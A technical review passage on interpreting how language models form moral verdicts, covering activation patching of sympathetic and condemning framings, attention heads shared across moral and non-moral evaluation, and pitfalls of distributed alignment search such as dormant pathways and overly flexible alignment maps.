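A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the base received the source's verdict. On the 83 dilemmas where the two scores differed by at least 2 points, copying the condemning state into the sympathetic run recovered 0.89 of the difference, and the reverse patch recovered 0.52.

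By these figures, for a dilemma with average scores, the condemning state would lower the sympathetic run's score from 0.1 to about −10.6. The sympathetic state would raise the condemning run's score from −12 to only about −5.7, so the answer would still be "No". The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the model's tendency to condemn, since a condemning state pushes the verdict in the direction the model already leans.

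Both recovery figures depend heavily on which dilemmas are included. On the 65 dilemmas where the scores differed by at least 4 points, they fell to 0.79 and 0.23. If these are plain averages, the sympathetic state must have recovered about 1.6 times the difference on the 18 excluded dilemmas, where dividing by a small difference inflates the ratio. The 0.23 figure is probably the better guide to how far a sympathetic state can soften a firmly condemning verdict.

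The researchers next asked whether the framing at layer 20 is just an early form of the verdict. For each dilemma, they subtracted the condemning state from the sympathetic one, and they found the four directions that best captured these differences. They then removed several sets of directions from the hidden state and measured how much the shift of 12.18 shrank:

| Directions removed | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 |
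|---|---|---|---|
| The one that raises "Yes" over "No" | 20% | 65% | 81% |
| The four framing directions | 76% | 99% | 94% |
| The same four, without any overlap with "Yes" over "No" | 82% | 82% | 52% |
| Four random directions (largest effect in 20 tries) | 23% | 5% | 29% |

At layer 20, most of the effect of framing runs through directions that do not themselves favor "Yes" or "No", but by layer 28 more of it runs through directions that do. The researchers measured the shrinkage on the same dilemmas they used to find the four directions, so it might be smaller on new dilemmas.

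Steering along one average direction has much less effect. In *Shingeki no Features*, a study of Gemma 3 4B with 40 *Attack on Titan* dilemmas, steering along the mean framing direction recovered less than 5 per cent of the difference in verdict. Framing probably changes the hidden state in different ways in different dilemmas, which a single average can't capture.

The framing direction may reflect a shift towards general agreement rather than a moral value such as good intent. In the tuned model, its peak alignment was 0.31 with "Yes" over "No" and 0.16 with "True" over "False", on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Alignment was only 0.09 with "right" over "wrong" and 0.07 with "justified" over "unjustified", although the model had to decide whether the actions were justified. Neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog" averaged 0.04.

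### What a retelling changes

Whether the shift in verdict is a mistake depends on what differs between the tellings. *Decoded but Unused* describes them as framings of the same event, but its printed examples differ in much more than tone:

| Event | Sympathetic telling | Condemning telling |
|---|---|---|
| A man kills most of the world's population | He narrates. Every nation has agreed to exterminate his people, and he found no other way to stop it. | A refugee boy whom he kills narrates. The man decided that his island mattered more than the rest of the world. |
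| Hodor, a servant, dies holding a door shut | He holds it without hesitation to save a girl he has carried since she was a child. | The family he served used him as a tool, and he could not have refused. |

Both versions of each event describe the same harm. In the first event, the sympathetic version gives the threat of extermination as a reason for the killing, and the condemning version omits it. The path model of blame would count this reason towards *R*, the variable for whether the agent's reasons justify the act. The versions of the second event differ in whether Hodor acts willingly and in whose actions the question is about. The obvious agent is Hodor in the sympathetic version and the family that left him there in the condemning one. A careful human judge would also answer these versions differently.

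The shift can therefore be explained without a shortcut based on harsh words, and one of the study's controls is evidence against such a shortcut. In ten dilemmas, the researchers kept the length, style and emotional vocabulary the same across the tellings. The average shift was still +10.78, and all ten dilemmas shifted towards "Yes". The tellings presumably still differed in what they stated about the people and their reasons, so this small set suggests that the model was responding to content.

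In 17 of the 100 dilemmas, the verdict shifted the wrong way, with the sympathetic telling judged more harshly. In 15 of those, a wrongdoer narrated the sympathetic telling in the first person. The researchers conclude that the model judged the deed rather than the narrator's attitude to it. A first-person account may also make it clearer that the wrongdoer knew what he was doing.

Some of the shift probably comes from the model recognizing the stories. When the researchers replaced the names in 40 of the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas with labels such as "Homeland H", the average shift fell from +8.96 to +6.19. The model may associate a named character with what readers have written about him, which no causal model of the scenario's stated facts includes.

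None of this connects the shift to intent in particular. The tellings change reasons, consent, agent and narrator together, so a state copied from one to the other could contain any of them. Experimenters would have to cross the telling with the factors, as with any other cue. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) shows that this kind of design can work inside a model. It crossed the style of moral reasoning, based on rules or on consequences, with whether the judgment was favorable. In three tuned models, it found a direction for each that was strongly correlated with its own label and almost uncorrelated with the other.

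### How far one token and a few models go

Raimondi and colleagues patched three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Konrad and colleagues patched one with 4 billion. All ten tuned models in the framing study showed the verdict shift, which ranged from +3.60 in Llama 3.1 8B to +17.75 in Qwen2.5 32B. But the study compared only Gemma 3 4B with its pretrained counterpart, so the evidence for a contrast between representing the framing and using it comes from one small model.

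The framing patches also changed only the last token, so later layers could still read the base's framing from the earlier tokens. This may be one reason why recovery was incomplete. Ten attention heads in layers 23 to 25, after the patched layer, accounted for 59 per cent of the shift when the researchers replaced their outputs with averages, while ten random heads made almost no difference. Some of these heads may have drawn on the unpatched story. Patching the story's tokens as well would show how much those tokens contribute.

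The design also includes no exposing pairs, because the predicted verdict is always the source's own. It would help to use a source from a different dilemma, for example by copying the condemning state of Hodor's story into the sympathetic telling of another event. If that moved the verdict as far as the matching story's state did, the copied state would contain a general condemnation and nothing specific to the event.

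*Causal Tongue-Tie* shows how much a control like this can matter. The study patched the last token in Qwen2.5 7B on 42 questions about cause and effect that the model had answered wrongly. A state from a matched question produced the correct answer in 57 per cent of cases, but a state from a randomly chosen question did so in 31 per cent. The paper attributes the 31 per cent to a mild tendency to answer "Yes" once the patch has scrambled the state.

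## Patching moral phrase pairs: a factor, a general evaluation or a cue word

*Causal Tongue-Tie* showed, using randomly chosen questions, that a patch can change an answer without carrying the information the researcher had in mind. The same could also be true of patches that change moral verdicts. The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" describes a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct and ends in the word "morally". A component that changes the answer could be responding to the moral content, to good and bad of any kind, or to the cue word.

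Comparing moral prompts with neutral ones can't distinguish these explanations. For example, Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, steered the moral answers of Llama 3 8B Instruct and confirmed that its answers to neutral prompts didn't change. A component that responds as much to rudeness as to cruelty could also pass that check. The later study by Liga and colleagues adds the missing comparison and appears to be the strongest test so far of whether the components that change a moral verdict respond to moral content.

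### Pairs that differ in one standard

The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other by some standard. The two versions differ in one to three tokens and have the same number of tokens, so they line up for patching.

| Standard | Pairs | Example (better / worse wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
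| Prudence (the agent's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

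The phrases in each moral pair differ in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty. Liga and colleagues call the prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence pairs "normative", because these also involve judging what someone does, but not by a moral standard.

Five people who did not know the intended labels rated 242 pairs, scoring from 0 to 3 how much the difference within each pair was a moral matter. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which at least four raters chose the intended better version and identified the intended kind of standard, and whose moral ratings matched the label. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 on the moral scale and the normative pairs 0.2.

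The main prompts begin with two sentences that encourage a good-or-bad answer, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad. Then comes the phrase, followed by either "is morally" or just "is". The verdict is the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving words, such as "wrong". The difference between a pair's two verdicts, called the gap, measures how strongly they favor the better version.

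They tested seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. Before running any model on the new pairs, they wrote down their hypotheses and how they would interpret each result.

### Shares instead of raw effects

To find attention heads that affect moral verdicts, the researchers used an older set of 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive controls. They ran a model on the worse version of a pair, replaced each head's output in turn with its output on the better version, and recorded how far the verdict moved. They kept the ten heads in each model whose effects on moral pairs most exceeded their effects on the controls.

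Raw effects make too many heads look specific to moral judgment. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs than on the controls, and the average effect over all heads was 2.25 times as large. With normative pairs that also ended in "is morally" as the comparison, that ratio fell to 1.03. The excess therefore came from other differences between the moral pairs and the original controls, which had different endings and answer words and did not involve judging anyone's conduct.

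They corrected for this by dividing each head's effect on a pair by the sum of all heads' effects on that pair:

share of head *h* = |effect of *h*| / Σ |effect of each head|

Suppose patching a head moves the verdict by 0.06 on a moral pair and 0.03 on a control, and the effects of all heads add up to 3 on the moral pair and 1.5 on the control. The raw effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but the head's share of the total is 2 per cent on both. Shares can be used to compare heads on the same pair, but a head's share is not the fraction of the verdict that it produces, because heads interact, so their separate effects need not add up to their joint effect.

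The main result is the ratio of the ten heads' average share on moral pairs to their average share on normative pairs. A ratio of 1 means the heads matter equally for both kinds of judgment. The researchers computed it only on the new pairs, because heads usually look more specialized on the pairs used to select them.

### The same heads for every kind of judgment

The table gives the ratio averaged over the models, with 97.5 per cent intervals in the first two rows and 95 per cent intervals in the others.

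| Prompt | Moral-to-normative ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two opening sentences, then a phrase ending in "is morally" | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.07 |
| Two opening sentences, then a phrase ending in "is" | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| Phrase ending in "is morally", nothing before it | 1.12 | 1.05 to 1.18 |
| Phrase ending in "is ethically", nothing before it | 1.14 | 1.08 to 1.21 |
| Phrase ending in "is socially", nothing before it | 1.08 | 1.02 to 1.14 |

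All five intervals lie between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had chosen in advance to represent no meaningful preference. A slight preference for moral pairs appears when a cue word is used alone, but more than half of that preference remains when the word is "socially".

These intervals reflect uncertainty about the choice of pairs, not about how other models would behave. Individual models also vary more than the averages. With the cue, the ratio varied from 0.83 in Llama 3.1 8B to 1.22 in Qwen2.5 14B, and only 8 of the 14 models had intervals entirely within the range. An experimenter who patches one model should therefore measure the ratio in that model.

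To check whether the ten heads were the wrong ones, the researchers chose ten new heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With the cue, these heads favored moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, while heads chosen the same way on normative pairs favored normative pairs by 1.01. The cue word doesn't explain the heads' role either, because their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads without "morally" in the prompt.

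The heads also respond when nobody does anything right or wrong. The researchers wrote further pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, and kept 58 of them. Without the cue, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the normative pairs (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.09). On pairs about things, such as the harvest, their share was about a fifth smaller. With the cue, their share on the raffle-type pairs was about halfway between their shares on the normative pairs and on the pairs about things. Language models, not people, checked the labels of the 58 pairs, but the labels are not hard to judge. The heads seem to be involved in evaluation generally, including whether an event is good or bad for someone.

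### Removing the heads

Patching shows that a head can move an answer, but not that the model depends on that head. The researchers therefore replaced the ten heads' outputs with their averages over all prompts. With the cue, the replacement removed a median of 23 per cent of the gap on moral pairs and 28 per cent on normative pairs, compared with about 1 per cent for ten random heads. In 10 of the 14 models, replacing the ten heads removed more of the moral gap than replacing any of 20 random sets.

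They repeated the test on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgments, half of them acceptable and half unacceptable. Removing the heads reduced the difference between the average verdicts on the two halves by 37 to 39 per cent, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 per cent. The heads therefore matter for text that the researchers did not write, but this test cannot show whether they are specific to morality, because every scenario calls for a moral judgment.

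The ranking of the scenarios changed much less than the size of the difference. With "morally" in the prompt, the chance that a random acceptable scenario scored higher than a random unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86. Much of the heads' contribution is therefore to the strength of the verdict, and other parts of the model still separate most acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones.

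The heads also matter less when the answer contains no evaluative word. When the models had to choose between the two versions of a moral pair, labeled A and B, removing the ten heads reduced the preference by 24 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random heads. But the effect of removing the ten heads exceeded that of every random set in only 6 of the 14 models. An experimenter who scores Ruth's verdict by the words "wrong" and "acceptable" may find different heads from one who offers two lettered options.

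Steering gives more direct evidence of a general good-or-bad signal. Liga and colleagues took half of the moral and normative pairs and computed the average difference between the last-token hidden states of the better and worse versions. They added this difference to the hidden states of other pairs, three quarters of the way through the network. In all 14 models, this raised approval by 40 to 240 per cent of the gap between a pair's two versions, whether the pair was moral, normative or descriptive.

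### Features that respond to "morally"

The researchers also looked for moral features in 14 sparse autoencoders trained on the internal states of seven of the models. They selected the features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, then varied the wording of the cue. The table shows how active these features were on moral pairs compared with prompts ending in "is morally". The figures are medians over the ten autoencoders from layer 7 or deeper.

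| Prompt | Activity on moral pairs |
|---|---|
| Phrase ending in "is morally" | 1.00 |
| Phrase ending in "is ethically" | 0.79 |
| Phrase ending in "is socially" | 0.50 |
| Phrase ending in "is logically" | 0.31 |
| "Morally speaking" first, ending in "is" | 0.18 |
| No cue, ending in "is" | 0.16 |

The features respond mostly to the last word. When a phrase about a harvest ended in "is morally", they were 70 to 99 per cent as active as on moral phrases with the same ending. A researcher who used only neutral prompts for comparison could have mistaken these features for representations of moral concepts.

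In most of the autoencoders, smaller sets of features, chosen because they separated moral from normative pairs, did respond more to moral content. But with the cue, 13 of the 14 autoencoders reconstructed the difference between the two versions of a pair less accurately than a guess of no difference would have. Failing to find a moral feature with them is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

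A cue word in the question need not spoil a swap between two scenarios about Ruth. If both prompts end in "is morally", a feature that responds only to "morally" is about equally active in the base and the source, so copying it changes little. The cue does affect which layer an experimenter should patch. The last token's hidden state first accounted for half of the gap at a median of 53 per cent of the network's depth without the cue and 67 per cent with it. In a 32-layer model, these are about layers 17 and 21, so a layer chosen without the cue may be too early for prompts that include it.

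### What is specific to moral pairs

The models do contain information about which standard applies. The researchers gave them a few example sentences followed by prompts such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is a matter of", then compared the probabilities of words for the five standards. The most probable standard matched the raters' choice 81 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

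This information has a small effect on the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers estimated which direction in the hidden state raises the probability of moral words such as "ethics" over words for the other standards. They derived this direction from the words, so it could not have been fitted to the phrase pairs they tested. Removing it, or swapping it for another standard's direction, lowered the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models. The preference fell about half as much or not at all for normative pairs, and hardly changed for descriptive pairs. The effect appeared almost only without the cue.

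The ten heads illustrate the difference between information that a probe can read and information that affects the answer. A classifier trained to identify which of the five standards a phrase involved was 83 per cent accurate on their output, but it did equally well on the output of ten random heads. These ten heads' share of the effect was about the same for all five standards.

The researchers came closest to varying a single moral factor in 23 sets of matched pairs that differ only in who bears the consequence. In one pair, a driver sets off with or without fastening a child's seatbelt, and in its counterpart the seatbelt is the driver's own. In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models' preference for the better version was significantly larger when another person was at risk, and it was significantly smaller in none. But removing the neurons most specific to moral pairs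 weakened both kinds of judgment about equally, and the researchers could not trace most of the difference between them to any component.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* puts more emphasis on the separation between moral concerns. It covers 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and finds a distinct direction for each of five concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty, which it describes as "partly disentangled". The researchers built some of these directions by subtracting the average hidden state for breaches of social convention from the average for violations of one moral concern. This should remove much of any general signal for "bad", since both averages come from violations, but some may remain because moral violations usually seem worse than breaches of convention. The two studies are compatible, because a model could represent each concern separately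 and still use the same heads to judge all of them.

### Why a general signal can pass for intent or consent

The moral pairs include some about harm and some about consent, but the paper doesn't report the heads' results separately for either. It divides the moral pairs only to count the neurons that respond differently to pairs about care than to the other moral pairs. These counts ranged from 13 to 1,900 per model and prompt. Liga and colleagues warn that such counts cannot distinguish a difference in standard from a difference in topic. They have released the pairs, code and result files, so other researchers could sort the moral pairs by factor and compute the heads' shares for each. The 80 pairs are spread over six areas, or about 13 per area on average, which is enough for a rough estimate at best.

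An experimenter who uses only minimal pairs can mistake the general signal for a specific factor. Suppose she thinks a subspace holds consent, so she copies its activations from the story in which Ruth's brother asked for a tattoo into the one in which he refused and Ruth tattooed him anyway. The verdict changes from "wrong" to "acceptable", as she predicted. But the same change would occur if the subspace held only an overall evaluation of how bad the scenario is, because the requested tattoo would be rated less bad.

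This happens whenever the base and source differ in a single factor, because swapping that factor turns the base into the source. A subspace that holds a general evaluation therefore passes every time, whether the factor is intent, harm or consent. Minimal pairs can help locate a part of the model that affects the verdict, but the experimenter needs exposing pairs, like those in the tattoo example, to identify what that part holds.

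The raffle phrases suggest another control. If *W* is the matrix that distributed alignment search has learned for intent, the experimenter can compute how the subspace changes between losing and winning a raffle, and add that change to a scenario about Ruth:

new state = base state + *W*ᵀ*W* × (state for losing − state for winning)

Nobody in the two phrases means any harm, so a subspace that holds only intent should have nearly the same value for both, and Ruth's verdict should not change. If the verdict becomes harsher, the subspace contains at least some general evaluation. The added change should be about as large as the change in a normal swap, since a very small one might do nothing and a very large one could damage the model's answer. Liga and colleagues' steering direction would probably fail this control, because it closely resembled the direction they computed from descriptive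 pairs alone.

Pairs about conduct are less suitable than the raffle pair. If Ruth was rude to her brother that morning, a reader might reasonably suspect that she also meant to hurt him.

### Factors combined in one scenario

Liga and colleagues do not test how a model combines factors. Each of their pairs has one better and one worse version, and none crosses intent with harm or consent. A model that counts bad signs and one in which consent cancels blame could both use the same ten heads for the final evaluation, so the study's finding about what those heads do doesn't favor either rule.

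The network could use a shared set of heads and still have separate values for intent, harm and consent earlier on. Every equation for blame in the earlier examples combines its factors into one number, *B*. If the heads carry something like *B*, they should work the same way for all moral pairs, and possibly for manners and raffles as well. Finding the separate factors would then require examining the components that feed the heads. The researchers traced the inputs to the heads and found that moral and normative pairs differed by no more than a few percentage points, but they did not compare harm pairs with consent pairs.

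Their selection method also favors heads that affect many kinds of moral judgment. They ranked heads by average effect over 73 moral pairs from 16 ethical domains. If one pair in ten depended on consent, a head that affected only those pairs would have an average effect one tenth as large as its effect on them, and would be unlikely to reach the top ten. Choosing new heads on half of the new moral pairs has the same problem, because those pairs also mix several moral concerns.

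Equal shares also don't mean that a head passes on the same information each time. Its output is a vector with many dimensions, so one part could respond to consent and another to manners. Copying the whole output copies both parts, and Liga and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell exactly what a head computes. An experimenter could look for more specific heads by ranking them on consent pairs alone and then testing them on the tattoo scenarios. Copying a consent head's output from the requested tattoo into the practice after a refusal should leave the verdict at "acceptable", since consent doesn't make a harmless act worse. Copying it into the forced tattoo should change the verdict from "wrong" to "acceptable". A head that carries only a general evaluation would give both results too, so the experiment also needs the practice after a refusal as the source and the requested tattoo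 as the base. Both scenarios are acceptable, so copying a general evaluation should leave the verdict unchanged, while copying the refusal should change it to "wrong".

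## When a successful or failed swap misleads

Even if a subspace for intent passes the exposing pairs, the cue controls and the raffle control, the model may not compute Ruth's intent there, or may not base its verdict on it. Researchers who study these methods have found several ways this can happen. A failed swap can mislead the experimenter just as easily.

### An intent value made of words

Geiger and colleagues decomposed a BERT subspace that behaved like a judgment about two words and found that it held the two words themselves. The same test could show whether a subspace that seems to encode Ruth's intent instead holds the word "deliberately" and the name of what she was aiming at.

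Take four scenarios in which Ruth's brother has refused a tattoo and the needle ends up missing his arm. Only one of them involves an intent to injure him:

| | Toward the practice sheet | Toward his arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth moves the needle deliberately | No intent to injure | Intent to injure |
| Ruth moves the needle accidentally | No intent to injure | No intent to injure |

The test has four steps:

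1. She uses distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a subspace that behaves like intent, and freezes that rotation.
2. She writes a finer causal model, in which the subspace holds the adverb and the target separately and later layers combine them.
3. She trains a second rotation inside the subspace to find the part that holds the target. Geiger and colleagues gave this part half of the subspace.
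4. She scores swaps of that part against the finer model.

The most informative pair has a base story with "deliberately" and the practice sheet, and a source story with "accidentally" and his arm. Neither story contains an intent to injure. If the subspace holds only a finished intent value, that value is the same in both stories, so copying any part of it should leave the verdict at "acceptable". If the subspace holds words, copying the target alone puts "his arm" next to "deliberately", and the verdict should become "wrong". The other pairs are less useful. A finished intent value would match the finer model's predictions on 12 of the 16 ordered pairs, and so would a patch that does nothing, so a score of 75 per cent is no evidence that the subspace stores words.

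A high score for a rival causal model can be an early sign that a subspace stores the identities of words rather than the relation between them. In BERT, a rival that stored only the identity of one word scored up to 96 per cent, before anyone looked inside the subspace. In the network that compares pairs of objects, the equivalent rival never scored above 55 per cent, and the decomposition test failed there too. Geiger and colleagues ran that test on only one layer of BERT, the ninth of twelve. The relation between the words also scored up to 100 per cent at layer 11, where BERT may have stored it as a single value. An experimenter who finds word identities in one layer should therefore repeat the test in later layers.

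Finding words inside the subspace does not settle what it represents, either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state itself, from its content, the outside condition the state stands for. What fixes the content is an open question in philosophy, and candidates include the inputs that produce the state and the behavior that follows from it. If later layers produce condemnation for "deliberately" with "his arm" but not for "deliberately" with "the practice sheet", the two words together function as an intent value. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct breakdown into parts, so it could be useful to describe the subspace both in terms of words and in terms of intent.

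The descriptions do make different predictions for a sentence such as "She waited until he looked away and lowered the needle", which has no adverb like "deliberately". A subspace that holds only the adverb and the target would have no relevant information to transfer from this sentence. If swaps between it and the "deliberately" version work in both directions, calling the value "intent" is much easier to defend.

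### Pathways that are normally silent

A swap can also change the verdict through a part of the network that ordinary prompts never use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* how this happens when a learned subspace mixes two directions. One direction tracks the factor but has no effect on later layers. The other affects the answer but is dormant, meaning it has the same value for every ordinary input.

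The effect can occur in a state made up of only two numbers, *a* and *d*. Suppose *a* is 1 in deliberate stories and 0 in accidents, but no later layer reads it. The dormant number, *d*, is 0 in every story, but later layers add 4*d* to the score for "wrong". The base is the accident, with the state (0, 0), and the source is the deliberate story, with the state (1, 0). If DAS has learned the direction halfway between *a* and *d*, the swap copies the part of the difference between the two states that lies along that direction, which changes the accident's state to (0.5, 0.5). Because *d* is now 0.5, the score for "wrong" rises by 2.

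The swap changes the verdict as predicted, on new stories as well as on the training pairs. But the model never used *a* in its judgments, and its ordinary verdict may depend on the words "by accident" at another token. Copying the whole state reveals the problem, because it changes *a* to 1, leaves *d* at 0 and has no effect on the verdict. As before, this comparison makes sense only on pairs where the predicted verdict matches the source's verdict.

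*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a related example in which nothing is dormant. The output is *h*₁ − *h*₂ plus the average of *h*₃ and *h*₄. On ordinary inputs *h*₁ always equals *h*₂, so the two cancel. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only *h*₂ into the base gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, the source's answer, even though *h*₂ never affects the output on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

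Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply to Makelov, Lange and Nanda that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the subspaces had been trained and evaluated. The dispute is partly about what to call an illusion, and an experimenter can check her own subspace without settling it. She splits the learned direction into the part that affects the output of later weights and the part that doesn't, and patches each alone. If the first part changes the verdict by itself, and its value differs between ordinary deliberate and accidental stories, the swap is using information that the model normally passes on.

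### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS searches only among rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows that, without that limit, some alignment map can match almost any network to almost any causal model.

For example, suppose a model has memorized the verdicts for all eight tattoo scenarios and never works out intent, harm or refusal. Each scenario still has its own hidden state, so a flexible map can act as a lookup table that lists the three factors beside each state. To swap intent, the map looks up the base's factors, replaces its intent with the source's, and inserts the state of the scenario with the resulting combination. If the base is the practice after a refusal and the source is the tattoo, the map inserts the state of the miss after a refusal, and the model answers "wrong", as the causal rule predicts. All 64 pairs succeed, and they would also succeed for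 harm or refusal, even though the model contains none of these variables.

This construction requires that different scenarios have different hidden states, that the model already gives the causal rule's verdicts, and that the map can take any shape. The first two conditions are common in a large model that has passed the behavioral checks, so the shape of the map is the condition an experimenter can control. The published proof relies on similar assumptions about the network and a sufficiently powerful map.

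Restricting the map to a rotation restores much of the test's value. The swap then adds a shift that depends only on how far apart the base and source are within the subspace, so the same subspace has to work for tattoos, piercings and car doors, and memorizing the tattoo stories is not enough. But a rotation is not very restrictive when there are few stories. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for almost any set of a few thousand hidden states, some direction separates the stories labelled deliberate from those labelled accidental, however the experimenter assigns the labels. That direction may not move the verdict, but its existence is another reason to score swaps on stories not used in the search.

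Restricting the search to rotations has a drawback, which Geiger and colleagues acknowledge. If the model stores intent along a curved surface, a rotation will find it only imperfectly. A sensible compromise is to start with the rotation, allow more flexibility in steps, and report the score at each step alongside the same search's score on a copy of the network with random weights. If the rotation scores 70 per cent on the real model and 50 on the random copy, while the most flexible map scores 100 on both, only the rotation's result is evidence about the model.

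### States the network never produces

The lookup table always inserts a state that the model produces by itself, so a check for unnatural states would not catch it. Ordinary swaps, however, often create unnatural states. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius *r*, with intent on one axis and harm on the other. Take one state at the extreme right of the circle and another at the top, and combine the first state's intent with the second state's harm. The combined state is *r*√2 from the center, about 41 per cent further out than any natural state can be. Among convex regions, only a box with sides parallel to the axes keeps every swapped state inside.

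Grant and colleagues then measured how far three methods move a model's states from its natural ones. The methods were adding an average difference between two groups of states, passing a state through a sparse autoencoder, and swapping with Boundless DAS on the price task. The first two used Llama 3 8B Instruct. The measure was the earth mover's distance, which is how far the cloud of altered states would have to move to match the natural cloud. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. Grant and colleagues point out that this does not make the methods invalid.

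The difference between altered and natural states is harmless to most claims if it lies along directions that the later layers ignore, but harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms, if it activates a hidden pathway. In their example, a small network tells class A from class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B state changes the answer to A, but for one of the two B states, the change comes entirely from a unit that stays at zero for every natural input. When they move the altered state back into the range of natural class A states, the answer no longer changes. Liga and colleagues steered moral verdicts by adding an average difference, so the same check would be useful there.

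A harmful change can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the altered state gives the expected answer, A, in some contexts, but in others it gives a third answer, C, which no natural state would give there. In Ruth's case, a swap could turn "acceptable" into "wrong" in every tattoo story without a child, but make the model refuse to answer when the same story mentions one.

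How serious the problem is also depends on what the experimenter claims. A hidden pathway does not make her wrong if she claims only that changing this subspace changes the verdict, but it does if she claims that the model normally judges Ruth by reading Ruth's intent from this subspace.

Grant and colleagues' remedy gives DAS a second objective, which compares each patched state with natural states that have the same values. For the practice after a refusal with the tattoo's intent, the right comparison is the miss after a refusal. The experimenter averages the hidden states of many such stories, and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

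penalty = *ε* × ½ × (‖*p* − *c*‖² − cos(*p*, *c*))

Here *p* is the patched state, *c* is the average of the natural states, cos is the cosine of the angle between them, and *ε* sets the strength of the penalty. On the price task, small values of *ε* reduced the distance from natural states without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Suitable comparisons were rare in that task because prices vary continuously, but a balanced set of stories about Ruth has one for every swap because it contains every combination of factors.

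In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99 per cent in both cases. Subspaces trained this way also transferred better to classes they had not seen, and the distance explained 73 per cent of the variation in transfer. The evidence for better transfer comes only from this simple task. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance makes a hidden pathway less likely but doesn't rule one out. The penalty also discourages harmless differences, and they have no general method for telling these from harmful ones.

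### What counts as changing intent

So far, "swapping intent" has meant copying whatever part of the hidden state gives the predicted verdicts. That definition could make the causal model impossible to refute.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the danger with a dialogue between two researchers. Sofia believes *A* causes *B* and predicts that setting *B* to 5 will leave *A* unchanged. Omar does something that makes *B* equal 5, but *A* changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on *A* too, and asks him to try again. She accepts an experiment only when the result matches her prediction, so no result could prove her wrong.

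They prove that this problem is hard to avoid. They list four reasonable requirements for deciding which real action counts as which intervention in a causal model:

- An action with the same result as an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- A single action doesn't count as two interventions with different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the researcher considers.
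- An action that creates dependencies that the model's graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Any rule that meets all four requirements is circular for every action that changes the data. Under such a rule, every causal model that fits the ordinary data also passes every experiment. Researchers must therefore give up at least one requirement, for example by counting only actions that change a single variable, or only the simplest action that has the desired effect.

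DAS comes close to Sofia's position because it selects the subspace that gives the predicted verdicts. If an intent swap fails at layer 15, the experimenter can say that it wasn't really a swap of intent and try layer 16. Testing the subspace on new stories helps, since it can still fail there. It is safer to define the swap without using the verdict. The experimenter could choose the subspace that changes the answer to "Did Ruth mean to hit her brother?" while leaving the answers about harm and consent alone, then freeze it and test the verdicts. A wrong verdict would then count against her equation for blame.

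An intent variable may also combine things that have different effects. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of total cholesterol, using a simplified model in which one type raises the risk of heart disease and the other lowers it. A causal model fitted to ordinary data predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise the heart disease score by 0.5, but if the whole increase comes from the harmful type, the score rises by 2. Intent could behave the same way, because Cushman's volunteers gave belief about twice the weight of desire when they assigned blame. A source in which Ruth foresees the injury without wanting it should therefore have more effect than one in which she wants it without expecting it, even if the experimenter labels both "intent". The experimenter needs to state which one the label means, or give them separate variables.

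Jørgensen and colleagues make an exception for neural networks. A network is a causal model with a known structure, so it is clear what it means to set one of its internal numbers. This answers the objection for the patch itself, but not for interpreting those numbers as "intent", which still depends on the alignment.

### Why a failed swap is weak evidence

If copying the supposed intent value never changes the verdict, the model may have no such value. The experimenter may also have looked in the wrong place or for the wrong variable. The results of Geiger and colleagues show how much these choices matter. Both of their networks answered every test question correctly, and the table shows the IIA at the three layers they examined in each, where guessing would score about 50 per cent:

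| Network and causal model | First layer examined | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs, both relations stored | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Comparing pairs, only the first object stored | 52% | 53% | 51% |
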